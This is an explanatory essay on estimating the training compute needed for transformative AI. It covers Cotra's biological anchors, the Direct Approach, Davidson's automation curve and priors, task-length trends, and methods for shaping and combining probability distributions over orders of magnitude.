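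Real training would probably mix short examples with long ones, and the average length depends heavily on the mixture. If only 1 percent of examples last a year, the average is at least 3.7 days. Cotra also tried a rule in which a fraction q of the data goes to one-second examples, the same fraction of the remainder goes to ten-second examples, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody in 2020 had a good way to choose q, yet lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the average example from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and raises the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude.

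Developers now train language models mostly on next-word prediction and then on trial and error over longer problems, and the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is some evidence for the short and medium horizons, since few if any of the training examples lasted a year. It doesn't settle whether longer horizons are needed for work such as running a research program, where a bad early decision may take months to show.

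The number of examples is also uncertain. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an online essay, explains why longer horizons should require more training examples. They make each estimate of how to adjust the parameters noisier, and averaging out the noise takes proportionally more examples. One reader interpreted its evidence as consistent with any value of α from about 0.3 to 1.6. The effect of this uncertainty is limited because any version of the formula has to fit existing networks. Going from 10^11 parameters to 3 × 10^14 is an increase of 3.5 orders of magnitude, so changing α by 1.3 changes the number of examples by about 4.5 orders, which is still more than the gap between Cotra's short and medium anchors.

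### Writing that an expert can't tell from a person's

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) estimated, without reference to the brain, how much computing power it would take to train a language model until an expert reader could no longer tell its scientific writing from a scientist's. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls this the Direct Approach.

The method starts from a scaling law, a formula for how well a network performs given its size and training data. DeepMind had published one in 2022, after training more than 400 language models, and used it to design a model called Chinchilla. Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. With N parameters and D tokens of training text, and with the values that Epoch AI uses:

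loss = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited training, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Any loss above E, called the excess loss, reflects a difference between the model's writing and people's that a perfect judge could detect given enough text. To be 90 percent sure whether a person or the model wrote a passage, the judge would need to read a number of tokens equal to about 1.76 divided by the excess loss, so halving the excess loss doubles the number of tokens needed.

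Human experts need more text than a perfect judge. Barnett and Besiroglu call the ratio the slowdown factor, and a poll of Epoch AI's staff put its median at 53. The staff also guessed how long a model would have to go undetected before it could automate science. Their 80 percent interval ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of 21,000, or nearly four scientific papers of average length. The calculation with the middle values goes like this:

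1. If a human expert needs 21,000 tokens, a perfect judge needs 21,000 / 53, or about 400.
2. The excess loss must therefore be 1.76 / 400, or about 0.0044.
3. The cheapest way to get there is a network of 1.8 × 10^15 parameters that sees 4.7 × 10^18 tokens.
4. Training it takes 6 × (1.8 × 10^15) × (4.7 × 10^18), or about 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

Barnett and Besiroglu published the full distribution as a graph, without printing its median. The distribution is very wide. The two inputs based on opinion are enough to produce an 80 percent interval from about 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Requiring ten times as much undetectable text multiplies the compute needed by about three million, and so does making the judge ten times more discerning.

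In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett suggests a shortcut in which one judges how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently, infers the slowdown factor from that length, and extrapolates. His central range for the required compute was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, with a hard upper bound of about 10^40. He thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he expected the existing forecasting models to be worse.

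The result is supposed to be an upper bound because a model that experts can't tell from a scientist must be about as competent as one, but a model can be competent without imitating a scientist well. For example, a program can play superb Go in a style that no one would mistake for a human's. Epoch AI wanted an estimate rather than a bound, so it moved the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. It multiplied each value's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, which lowers 10^35 to about 10^32. Epoch reasoned that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, but this doesn't justify 5/7 in particular.

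The bound depends on several assumptions. The scaling law has to hold for about ten more orders of magnitude, and it has to apply to scientific writing even though DeepMind fitted it to internet text. Somebody has to find nearly 5 × 10^18 tokens of training data, far more text than the internet contains. Writing a good paper also has to be a valid proxy for doing the research. Barnett argues that it can be, since a sound and honest paper is normally the end product of real experiments.

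The slowdown factor could also make the "upper bound" too low, because a model needs less compute to pass a worse judge. If human experts overlook the mistakes that make research worthless, a model could pass the test and still be a poor scientist. With a perfect judge instead of a human, the same 21,000 tokens would require about 10^46 FLOP. A reader of Barnett's post raised a related worry, that a model might lower its average loss by training on text unrelated to science and get no better at research.

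Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting*, a 2024 explanation of the method, reports that plausible changes to the two polled inputs could delay the median date by decades. It also reports that Epoch AI's researchers tried to reproduce DeepMind's scaling law and found inconsistencies in the data. Such inconsistencies matter because the compute estimate is very sensitive to the law's exponents. Epoch AI gave each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05, and raising the data exponent by that much, from 0.28 to 0.33, cuts the required compute from 5 × 10^34 FLOP to 7 × 10^31.

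Still, people can measure some of these inputs. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to identify its author quickly and with well-calibrated confidence. This would measure the slowdown factor directly. They also suggested applying the method to chess and Go, where the compute used to master each game is known. No comparable experiment could settle whether the evolution anchor is right.

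### A share of the work people do

AI will probably take over some jobs long before others, so a single compute threshold leaves out much of the transition. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) instead uses a curve relating effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks AI can do. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020, and counts AI as able to do it only if adapting the work would be profitable and take organizations less than a year.

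Davidson's central estimate was that full automation would require 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of the early 2020s. He estimated that 20 percent automation would require 10^32 FLOP and 1 percent would require 10^30. He combined seven considerations to estimate the gaps between these requirements, including how AI abilities grow with model size and how animals' behavior varies with brain size.

In 2025 a forecaster named Crox checked where existing systems fell on this curve. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relies on the same work for its finding that Cotra and Davidson underestimated the growth of effective compute.) Crox's revision has four steps:

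1. Estimate the size of the best systems of late 2024. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 model with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which better algorithms since 2022 raised to roughly 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP. For OpenAI's o1, Crox guessed the model's size from the price of using it and got about 10^27.
2. Estimate how much of AI research such systems could automate. Crox chose 2.5 percent, within a range of 1 to 10 percent.
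3. Keep Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1 and 100 percent. Early progress along the curve is quick, so 2.5 percent is about 0.7 orders above 1 percent, which leaves 5.3 to go.
4. Multiply: 10^27 × 10^5.3 ≈ 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP for full automation.

The compute requirement falls by a factor of 5,000, almost entirely because Davidson's curve required 10^30 FLOP for even 1 percent automation. Existing systems already seemed to automate that much with a thousandth of the compute.

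Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to support with data. The evidence included tests in which AI systems matched skilled people who had half an hour for a software task, or about four hours for a research engineering problem. A rough check is to ask what researchers would pay. One percent of a $500,000 salary is about $400 a month, and a researcher on that salary might well spend as much on AI tools. Fortunately the choice makes only a moderate difference. Reading the other starting points off the same curve gives:

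1 percent: 10^27 × 10^6 = 10^33 FLOP

2.5 percent: 10^27 × 10^5.3 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

10 percent: 10^27 × 10^4.5 ≈ 3 × 10^31 FLOP

The width of the gap matters more, and Crox took it from Davidson without new evidence. A conservative scenario with a starting share of 1 percent and a gap of eight orders of magnitude requires 10^35 FLOP. An aggressive scenario with a starting share of 10 percent and a gap of 4.5 orders requires about 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The second step also has a mismatch, because the starting share is for AI research, much of which is programming, while the gap covers all cognitive work. If AI is better at programming than at most jobs, 2024 systems were lower on Davidson's curve than Crox supposed, and the true requirement is higher.

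Crox estimates the compute required with 2022 algorithms, while Cotra uses 2020 algorithms. At Crox's rate of algorithmic progress, a factor of three a year, those two years change the requirement by about one order of magnitude. His central estimate is therefore about 2 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which falls between Cotra's short and medium anchors. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though Davidson had Cotra's report to draw on, so the two methods are not fully independent.

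### The length of a task

Since 2025 many forecasters have preferred to use the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which they can measure every few months. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a given AI system succeeds half the time. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains why this length is evidence of a system's limits. People can usually do better on a hard task by spending more time on it, but an AI system given a task beyond its range soon stops improving, however long it works.

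The same article traces the idea of a horizon back to Cotra, but Cotra's horizon is the length of one training example, while METR's is the length of task that a finished system can handle. If long tasks required equally long training examples, the two horizons would grow together, and so would the compute needed for training. When METR's horizon grows faster than the training examples do, skills are carrying over from short problems to long ones, as Cotra thought they might.

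The AI Futures Model used this trend to estimate the compute requirement for its Automated Coder. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose today's best system can do eight-hour tasks, each doubling of that length takes half an order of magnitude more effective compute, and automating a programmer's job requires tasks of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is eight doublings, so the requirement is four orders of magnitude above today's largest run. If tasks of one working month are enough, it is only 2.2 orders above. If the threshold is still one year but each doubling takes 10 percent fewer orders of magnitude than the one before, it is 2.8 orders above.

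This method doesn't require an estimate based on the brain, a slowdown factor, or a guess about what share of research AI can do now. Forecasters can see within months whether the trend is holding. But they have to choose the task length at which a job counts as automated and decide whether the trend will change. They also have to assume that tidy test tasks resemble real work, which has vague goals and involves other people. Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model from 2025, is closer to Davidson's approach. In GATE, the share of automated tasks rises with effective compute, and the amount needed for full automation is an uncertain input. This makes the uncertainty explicit but doesn't provide a basis for choosing the distribution.

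The recent acceleration in the trend is especially hard to judge. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a skeptical essay from 2025, accepts that task lengths had begun to double faster, but notes that only two ways of improving models produced all the progress on record. The first was larger training runs on text, and the second was further training of the resulting model, including by trial and error. A switch from one to the other could produce a single jump in speed that looks like steady acceleration. This is a fair warning about any curve fitted to so short a history. The essay also doubts that the second kind of training could achieve much on its own, partly because one paper claimed that it brought out no new abilities. Progress since then has made that doubt much harder to defend.

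### Trial and error, and thinking time

Most of the estimates above come from a period when developers improved models mainly by training them on more text. Two later changes make "training compute" harder to interpret.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. If a model with 10^11 parameters writes a million tokens while attempting a long programming task, generating them takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP and learning from them takes another 6 × 10^17. All of that compute may yield only one pass-or-fail result. In ordinary training on text, each predicted token takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP and gets its own correction. Feedback on the long task therefore requires over a million times as much compute as feedback on a single token, which is the effect that Cotra's horizon length describes.

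How much this raises the requirement depends on how many attempts the model needs. Cotra's formula gives about 10^12 attempts for a network of this size, or 8 × 10^29 FLOP. But a model that has already learned much from text may need far fewer. A hundred million attempts would take 8 × 10^25 FLOP, four orders of magnitude less. We can't use a scaling law for text to choose between these totals.

Reinforcement learning also undermines the Direct Approach. It can make a model better at a job while making its writing less like a person's. By Barnett and Besiroglu's measure, the model would then get worse even as it became more useful. Their upper bound could still hold, but a forecaster could no longer use the excess loss to tell how close current systems are to advanced AI.

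A model can now also do better by computing for longer before it answers, as o1 did in 2024. The same trained system therefore has different abilities depending on how much computation it uses per answer. Suppose letting it work 100 times longer on each answer improves it as much as ten times as much training compute would. A task that needs 10^32 FLOP of training when the model answers quickly would then need only 10^31 when it works longer, but each answer would take 100 times as much computation.

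Some forecasters count thinking time as an algorithmic improvement, which increases the effective compute of a training run. But the size of the increase depends on the task, since thinking time has so far helped most in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a model can check its steps. Davidson left running costs out of his measure. He reasoned that a chip performing 10^14 FLOP per second rented for about $1 an hour, so matching a brain would cost around $10 an hour. AI would therefore be cheaper than a person almost as soon as it could do the job. But he noted that the first system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. If so, a forecaster needs to state the running cost along with the compute requirement, because training a system that can do a scientist's job for a scientist's salary may take much more compute than training one that can do it at any price.

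## Spreading probability across orders of magnitude

Each method so far produces a single estimate, such as 10^32 FLOP, that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. To turn it into a distribution, the forecaster has to decide how far off the estimate might be, in which direction, and how quickly the probability should fall for values further from it. These choices matter most for the near future, because the chance that advanced AI arrives soon depends on the probability given to compute requirements far below the estimate.

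### Why the scale is logarithmic

Spreading probability over exponents gives each order of magnitude its own share. If a forecaster knows only that the requirement is below 10^38 FLOP and instead spreads the probability evenly over all the numbers up to that limit, 90% of it falls above 10^37, and the chance that 10^29 FLOP is enough is one in a billion. The forecast is then nearly certain that advanced AI needs an enormous amount of compute, even though the forecaster knows only an upper limit.

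The logarithmic scale also suits the errors in these estimates. The estimates are products of guesses, and a guess about how often synapses fire tends to be off by some factor rather than by a fixed amount. Ordinary averages are misleading for the same reason. If the distribution is a bell curve on the log scale, centered at 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the average requirement in plain FLOP is 40,000 times the median, because a few huge values dominate it. Actual forecasts can be even wider. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that hers spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

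### Three shapes

In the formulas below, x is the exponent, so x = 32 means 10^32 FLOP.

A log-normal distribution is a bell curve in x, with center μ and spread σ (its standard deviation, in orders of magnitude):

chance that R ≤ 10^x = Φ((x − μ) / σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A log-normal distribution suits an estimate made by multiplying several uncertain factors, each as likely to be too high as too low. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and the sum of many independent errors tends towards a bell curve. Cotra used a log-normal for the brain's speed, which is roughly the number of synapses times the firing rate times the FLOP per spike.

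A log-uniform distribution gives every order of magnitude between two ends, a and b, the same probability:

chance that R ≤ 10^x = (x − a) / (b − a)

Spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude suits a forecaster who can justify both ends of a range but has no reason to prefer any value between them. Cotra used this method for horizon length, with an overall range of one second to 32 years. The lower end was close to the shortest problems researchers already trained models on, and the upper end was longer than our ancestors took to grow up and reproduce.

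A skewed distribution suits an estimate that is mainly an upper bound. The forecaster has an argument that some amount of compute would be enough, and expects that people will find something cheaper, but can't say how much cheaper. The usual choice is the skew-normal curve:

density at x = (2/ω) × φ((x − ξ)/ω) × Φ(α(x − ξ)/ω)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, ξ sets the location, ω sets the width and α sets the skew. When α is zero, the distribution is log-normal. A negative α moves probability to the left, and in the extreme case only the left half of a bell remains, with no probability above ξ. Cotra used a left skew for the evolution anchor, because researchers can probably improve on natural selection, and a right skew for the lifetime anchor, because a thousand lifetimes' worth of computation might be far too little. She gave both skewed curves a standard deviation of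 about five orders of magnitude.

To see how much the choice matters, take an estimate of 10^32 and ask how likely it is that 10^29 is enough:

log-normal with a spread of 2: Φ((29 − 32)/2) = Φ(−1.5) = 6.7 percent

log-uniform from 10^26 to 10^38: (29 − 26)/(38 − 26) = 25 percent

| Distribution | Below 10^26 | Below 10^29 | Below 10^32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, spread 2 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 50% |
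| Log-normal, spread 3.5 | 4% | 19% | 50% |
| Log-uniform, 10^26 to 10^38 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Left half of a bell ending at 10^32, ω = 2 | 0.3% | 13% | 100% |

The log-uniform gives almost four times the chance that the narrow log-normal does, mostly because it is wider. A log-uniform over 12 orders of magnitude has a standard deviation of 3.5 orders, and a log-normal with the same standard deviation gives 19 percent. Forecasters who disagree about the left tail should therefore compare the widths of their distributions before the shapes. Below 10^26, either log-normal gives a higher chance than the log-uniform, which assigns no probability there.

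### Multiplying guesses

When a forecaster multiplies uncertain quantities, their errors add on the log scale. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add. Errors with a common cause push the same way, so they add directly:

independent: σ² = σ₁² + σ₂²

shared: σ = σ₁ + σ₂

partly shared, with correlation ρ: σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

In the formula for the neural network anchors, an error in the model's speed, F, affects two inputs, because Cotra calculates the number of parameters by dividing F by a constant. F therefore enters the formula once directly and once, through the number of parameters, to the power 0.8. If F is uncertain by two orders of magnitude, training compute is uncertain by 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 orders. Drawing F and the number of parameters separately would wrongly give √(2² + 1.6²), or about 2.6 orders. With a median of 10^32 FLOP, that mistake lowers the estimated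 chance that 10^29 FLOP is enough from 20 percent to 12 percent.

Small independent errors add little to the total uncertainty when one error is much larger. A horizon length distributed log-uniformly across three orders of magnitude has a standard deviation of about 0.9 orders of magnitude, which raises the total only from 3.6 to 3.7. Improving the estimate of the brain's speed would therefore narrow the forecast much more than improving the estimate of the horizon length.

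Uncertain exponents behave differently, because their effect grows with the distance of the extrapolation. This is one reason why Cotra's curve for the genome anchor is narrower than those for the neural network anchors. Models with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes already existed in 2020, so an error in the exponent had less room to grow. (The bigger reason is that she took the number of bytes as known, while the brain's speed was a wide guess.)

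### Residual weight

A distribution around an anchor covers errors in the calculation but not the possibility that the anchor has nothing to do with the answer. Residual weight is probability that the forecaster sets aside for that case. With a weight w for requirements beyond all the anchors, and G(x) for the chance that the anchors give to 10^x or less,

chance that R ≤ 10^x = (1 − w) × G(x)

Cotra set w at 10 percent. She thought 25 percent would be defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50 percent or more. Her main argument for a low value was that AI training already looked far more efficient than evolution. By her estimate, all of AlphaStar's training took less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in one second. If training were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals with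 neurons. She also argued that experts who doubt machine learning are not usually thinking about training runs almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could afford, so their doubts are weak evidence about whether such a run would work.

The comparison with AlphaStar is good evidence about playing a particular game, but weaker evidence about learning new skills quickly, which Cotra thought might require evolution. If experts haven't considered runs of that size, their views can't give us much confidence that the runs would succeed either. Given the evidence available in 2020, 25 percent seems about as easy to defend as 10 percent. Progress since then has used a minute fraction of evolution's compute, which makes both figures look too high.

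Placing residual weight on high compute requirements has little effect on the near-term forecast. With the narrow log-normal above, a weight of 10 percent raises the median requirement by 0.3 orders of magnitude and lowers the chance that 10^29 FLOP is enough from 6.7 to 6.0 percent. Placing the same 10 percent below 10^29 FLOP instead raises that chance to 16 percent.

Cotra set aside no separate weight on the low side. She relied on the anchors' left tails and reduced the probability they gave to amounts of computing power that companies could already afford. But the anchors all assume that someone trains a single transformative model, and she told Filan that a collection of specialized models, with some conventional programming, might transform the economy sooner. Yudkowsky's point that new ideas can suddenly lower the requirement and the gap that Crox found between Davidson's curve and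 existing systems are further reasons for reserving some weight on the low side. These reasons don't determine how much weight to reserve, but zero is hard to defend.

### Counting failed attempts

A forecaster can also start from how long researchers have tried and failed to build AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next attempt after n failures and no successes. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failure gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies an absurd 50 percent chance that researchers would succeed in their first year.

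Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, p. In the simplest version:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1/p + n)

With p at 1/300, his central choice after looking at other ambitious technologies, the chance by 2036 falls to 4 percent.

He then redefines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the compute of the largest training run so far. It takes about 231 such increases to make an order of magnitude. Multiplying out the chances of failure gives a distribution over orders of magnitude:

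chance that the next y orders are enough = y / (c + s + y)

Here s is the number of orders of magnitude researchers have already tried since the count began, and c is the number of orders of magnitude from the starting point to the original median. To set p for these trials without relying on biology, Davidson assumes that doubling all past research effort is equivalent to about five doublings of compute. He bases this on an image-recognition benchmark, where better algorithms cut the compute needed 44-fold while research effort roughly doubled.

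His count starts with the compute that a dollar could buy in 1956, and his results imply that c is about 26.5. GPT-3 was 17.7 orders above the start. If chips became a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and spending on the largest run reached $100 million, compute would grow by another 3.3 orders:

3.3 / (26.5 + 17.7 + 3.3) = 7 percent

With spending of $100 billion, the result is 13 percent. (Developers have long since passed $100 million.)

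The results depend heavily on the starting point. In another version, Davidson starts at 10^21 FLOP, assuming that developers would need to run a brain-sized system for at least two weeks to debug it, and sets the median at evolution's 10^41. The two results become 13 and 22 percent. They rise despite the much higher median because the later start excludes most of the failures. Averaging several versions gives 15 percent by 2036. His overall estimate is 8 percent, which also takes into account calendar years and researchers' effort and starts with a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible.

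The right tail is extremely long. After updating on the failures up to GPT-3, the version without biology has a median 44 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, which is not a serious estimate. Under a log-uniform distribution, each failure makes the next order of magnitude more likely to succeed, because fewer remain. Which distribution is better depends on how firmly the forecaster believes in the upper end of the log-uniform range.

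A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual explanation of the method, objected that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and can't have a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials needn't be real, since the forecaster can judge the resulting distribution directly. That is fair, but the distribution then needs some other justification. The distribution is most useful as a check on people who give almost no chance to the next few orders of magnitude of computing power.

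### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, fixes the amount of compute and asks what people could build with it. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude.) Imagine that in 2016 every computer became a trillion times faster, with memory to match. Projects that used 10^23 FLOP in reality would have used 10^35. The chance that one of them would have produced transformative AI by the end of 2020 is roughly the chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough with the algorithms of that time. He sketches five projects:

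- Enlarge AlphaStar to the size of a human brain and train it on 30,000 video games, the text of the internet and conversations with billions of people.
- Train a successor to GPT-3 with 10^17 parameters, organize copies of it into bureaucracies that divide up tasks, and breed from the best bureaucracies.
- Rerun evolution in a simulated world, with shortcuts that make it a million times cheaper than the original.
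- Design machines by simulating a thousand variants over a thousand generations, much as engineers had already evolved an antenna for a NASA spacecraft.
- Simulate a rough copy of a scanned human brain and vary the details over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent probability that a trillionfold increase in training compute, to 10^35 FLOP, would be enough for advanced AI, and said it would have been 99 percent without an allowance for humility. Cotra's distribution gives about 50 percent. Carlsmith gave 65 percent, and 25 percent for a millionfold increase, to 10^29 FLOP. If the distribution is log-normal, Carlsmith's two answers imply a median of about 10^33 FLOP and a standard deviation of 5.7 orders of magnitude.

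The probability that one amount of compute is enough doesn't determine the rest of the curve. Suppose a forecaster starts with a log-normal centered at 10^35 with a spread of four orders of magnitude, then decides that 10^35 has an 80 percent chance of being enough. Scaling up everything below 10^35 and scaling down everything above it moves the median to 10^33. Kokotajlo used this method to show how far Cotra's forecast would shift, but called the result "obviously silly" because the curve drops sharply at 10^35. Sliding the whole curve to the left instead gives a median of 10^31.6. But the five projects are designed to use up 10^35 FLOP, so they give little reason to expect success at 10^29. Kokotajlo suggests asking about 10^29 or 10^41 when everyone agrees about 10^35, but it would be better to always ask about all three. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*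 covers a similar question about six more orders of magnitude.

Having five projects helps less if they could all fail for the same reason. If each had an even chance and they failed independently, the chance of all five failing would be about 3 percent, but it would be 50 percent if they all depended on the same missing idea. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that a similar search for a simulated nematode would cost about $3, yet he knew of no success. Kokotajlo replied that the brain project was the least likely of the five to work, though he gave it more than an even chance. An aerospace engineer added that simulations often lack good experimental data, such as measurements of how fuel sloshes in zero gravity, and that more compute can't supply it.

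These are good reasons to doubt 99 percent. But systems have since been able to do a day's programming work with only a tiny fraction of 10^35 effective FLOP, which makes Kokotajlo's 90 percent look more reasonable than Cotra's 50 percent.

### Common faults

Forecasters often choose the ends of a range because they look reasonable. In the log-uniform example, raising the upper end from 10^38 to 10^44 lowers the chance that 10^29 is enough from 25 to 17 percent, though the forecaster has learned nothing about small training runs. Another forecaster might set the upper end at the computing power needed to rerun evolution and spread probability evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude below it. Each order then gets 5 percent, but evolution by brute force would have no chance at the low end of that range, so the forecaster needs a separate argument that some other method could succeed there.

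Forecasters' intervals also tend to be too narrow. A log-normal with a spread of two orders of magnitude has an 80 percent interval that extends about 2.6 orders on each side of the median. If the forecaster's 80 percent intervals contain the true value only half the time, the spread should be 3.8, and the chance that 10^29 is enough rises from 6.7 to 21 percent. Cotra told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than her model's, to allow for errors in the model.

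Even a bell curve of the right width can have tails that are too thin. If it is centered at 10^32 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the chance that the requirement is below 10^24 is about one in 30,000. Few people could justify that much confidence with a calculation based on worms, synapses and guesses about training data. A Student's t distribution has a similar shape but thicker tails. With the same center and scale and three degrees of freedom, it puts the chance at about 1.4 percent.

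## Combining several estimates into one distribution

Cotra's six anchors give six distributions for the compute requirement, with medians from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, but a forecast needs a single distribution. The right way to combine them depends on whether they are rival hypotheses, of which at most one is right, or noisy measurements of the same number. In either case, the forecaster first has to make sure that the estimates describe the same event and assume algorithms from the same year.

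### Cotra's mixture

Cotra treated the anchors as rivals. She gave each one a weight and took the weighted average of their curves:

chance that R ≤ 10^x = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + ... + w₆F₆(x)

Here F₁(x) is the chance that 10^x FLOP is enough if the first anchor is right, and w₁ is the probability that the first anchor is right. The weights add up to 90 percent, and the remaining 10 percent is Cotra's residual weight.

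| Anchor | Weight | Running total | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% | 10^28 FLOP |
| Short horizon | 20% | 25% | 10^31 FLOP |
| Genome | 10% | 35% | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 15% | 80% | 10^38 FLOP |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% | 10^41 FLOP |
| None of them | 10% | 100% | Higher still |

An anchor counts as right if it describes the smallest amount of compute that would be enough, so at most one anchor can be right. If short training examples are enough, year-long ones might well be enough too, but only the method that needs less compute sets the requirement.

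Cotra started with the largest estimate and worked down. She put the chance that evolution's amount of compute or less would be enough at 90 percent, and the chance for the long-horizon anchor's amount or less at 80 percent, which left 10 percent for evolution. She regarded the long horizon as a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side, since it assumes that developers find no shortcut to teaching long-term skills. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because shortcuts such as human feedback could plausibly shorten the examples by two or three orders of magnitude, while the short horizon requires a cut of five or six.

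The weights also reflect what companies had failed to build by 2020. Cotra cut each curve to zero below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, left it alone above 10^27, and reduced it by degrees in between. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short horizon's. An anchor that loses probability this way should also lose weight, because it gave a good chance to something that didn't happen:

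new weight ∝ old weight × share of the curve that survives

She made this adjustment by judgment. By the formula, her final 5 percent for the lifetime anchor corresponds to about 7 percent before the cut.

Treating every anchor as a log-normal with a spread of 3.5 orders of magnitude gives a rough version of the combined curve. Cotra's curves differ in width and some are skewed, but the simplified mixture gives the same chance as hers, about 50 percent, that 10^35 FLOP is enough. It has a single broad peak near 10^34 FLOP, and the middle half of the probability runs from about 10^31.5 to 10^39.5 FLOP.

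A mixture is wide partly because its components are wide and partly because they disagree:

variance of the mixture = average of the variances + variance of the means

In the simplified version, excluding the 10 percent assigned to "none", the total variance is 12.3 + 11.9 = 24.2, which gives a standard deviation of 4.9 orders of magnitude. About half of the variance comes from not knowing which anchor is right, so the standard deviation would still be about 3.5 even if we knew every anchor's requirement exactly.

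### Rivals and measurements

Training examples can't average both ten seconds and a year, so the short and long horizons can't both be right. Splitting the difference between 10^31 and 10^38 would give 10^34.5, a figure that neither hypothesis supports. (The medium horizon happens to support it, but for its own reasons.)

Carlsmith's methods for estimating the brain's speed are different. Counting synapses and scaling up from the retina are two attempts to measure one quantity, and their errors may partly cancel. Suppose that one gives 10^15 FLOP per second with a spread of 1 order of magnitude, and the other gives 10^14 with a spread of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the standard method weights each exponent by 1/σ²:

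center: (1 × 15 + 0.44 × 14) / 1.44 = 14.7

spread: 1 / √1.44 = 0.83

The result is narrower than either estimate, as it should be, since two independent measurements contain more information than one.

Epidemiologists face the same choice when they merge the outputs of several disease models. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) consider projections that nobody can score afterwards because they depend on policies that may never be adopted. They advise choosing the method according to a hypothesis about why the models differ. The combined forecast should keep the disagreement if the models describe alternative futures, but treat it as noise that should cancel out if they are imperfect attempts at a single distribution. This also seems the right approach for forecasters of advanced AI, who have no record of past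 arrivals to guide their choice.

A compute forecast often has to combine estimates in both ways. The forecaster can merge several measurements of the brain's speed into one narrower estimate, use it to calculate the requirement under each anchor, and then mix the anchors.

### Three rules, one example

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two normal distributions for the arrival date, one centered on 2031 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years and the other centered on 2051 with a standard deviation of 6 years.

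Averaging probabilities means choosing a date and averaging the two chances of arrival by then. The chance of arrival by the start of 2037 is almost 100 percent under the early view and 1 percent under the late view, so the average is about 50 percent. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool, and Cotra used it. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* that each weight can be read as the probability that its component is the true one.

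Averaging quantiles means choosing a probability and averaging the two dates. The early view reaches 10 percent in early 2029 and the late view in 2043, so the combined forecast reaches it in 2036. On a graph of the cumulative curves, this finds the halfway point horizontally instead of vertically. For normal distributions, the result is another normal whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the originals:

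mean: (2031 + 2051) / 2 = 2041

standard deviation: (1.5 + 6) / 2 = 3.75

A normalized geometric average, also called a logarithmic pool, multiplies the densities after raising each to the power of its weight, then rescales the result so that it adds up to 100 percent:

combined density ∝ f₁(t)^0.5 × f₂(t)^0.5

A date gets a high density only if neither view thinks it very unlikely. Because the early view is so narrow, its density falls much faster than the late view's, and the combined center ends up close to 2031:

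mean: 2031 + 20 × (1/6²) / (1/1.5² + 1/6²) = 2032.2

standard deviation: √(2 / (1/1.5² + 1/6²)) = 2.1

| Rule | Result | Before 2034 | 2037 to 2045 | After 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | Peaks near 2031 and 2051 | 49% | 7% | 42% |
| Average the quantiles | One peak, at 2041 | 3% | 71% | 14% |
| Geometric average | One peak, near 2032 | 81% | 1% | Almost none |

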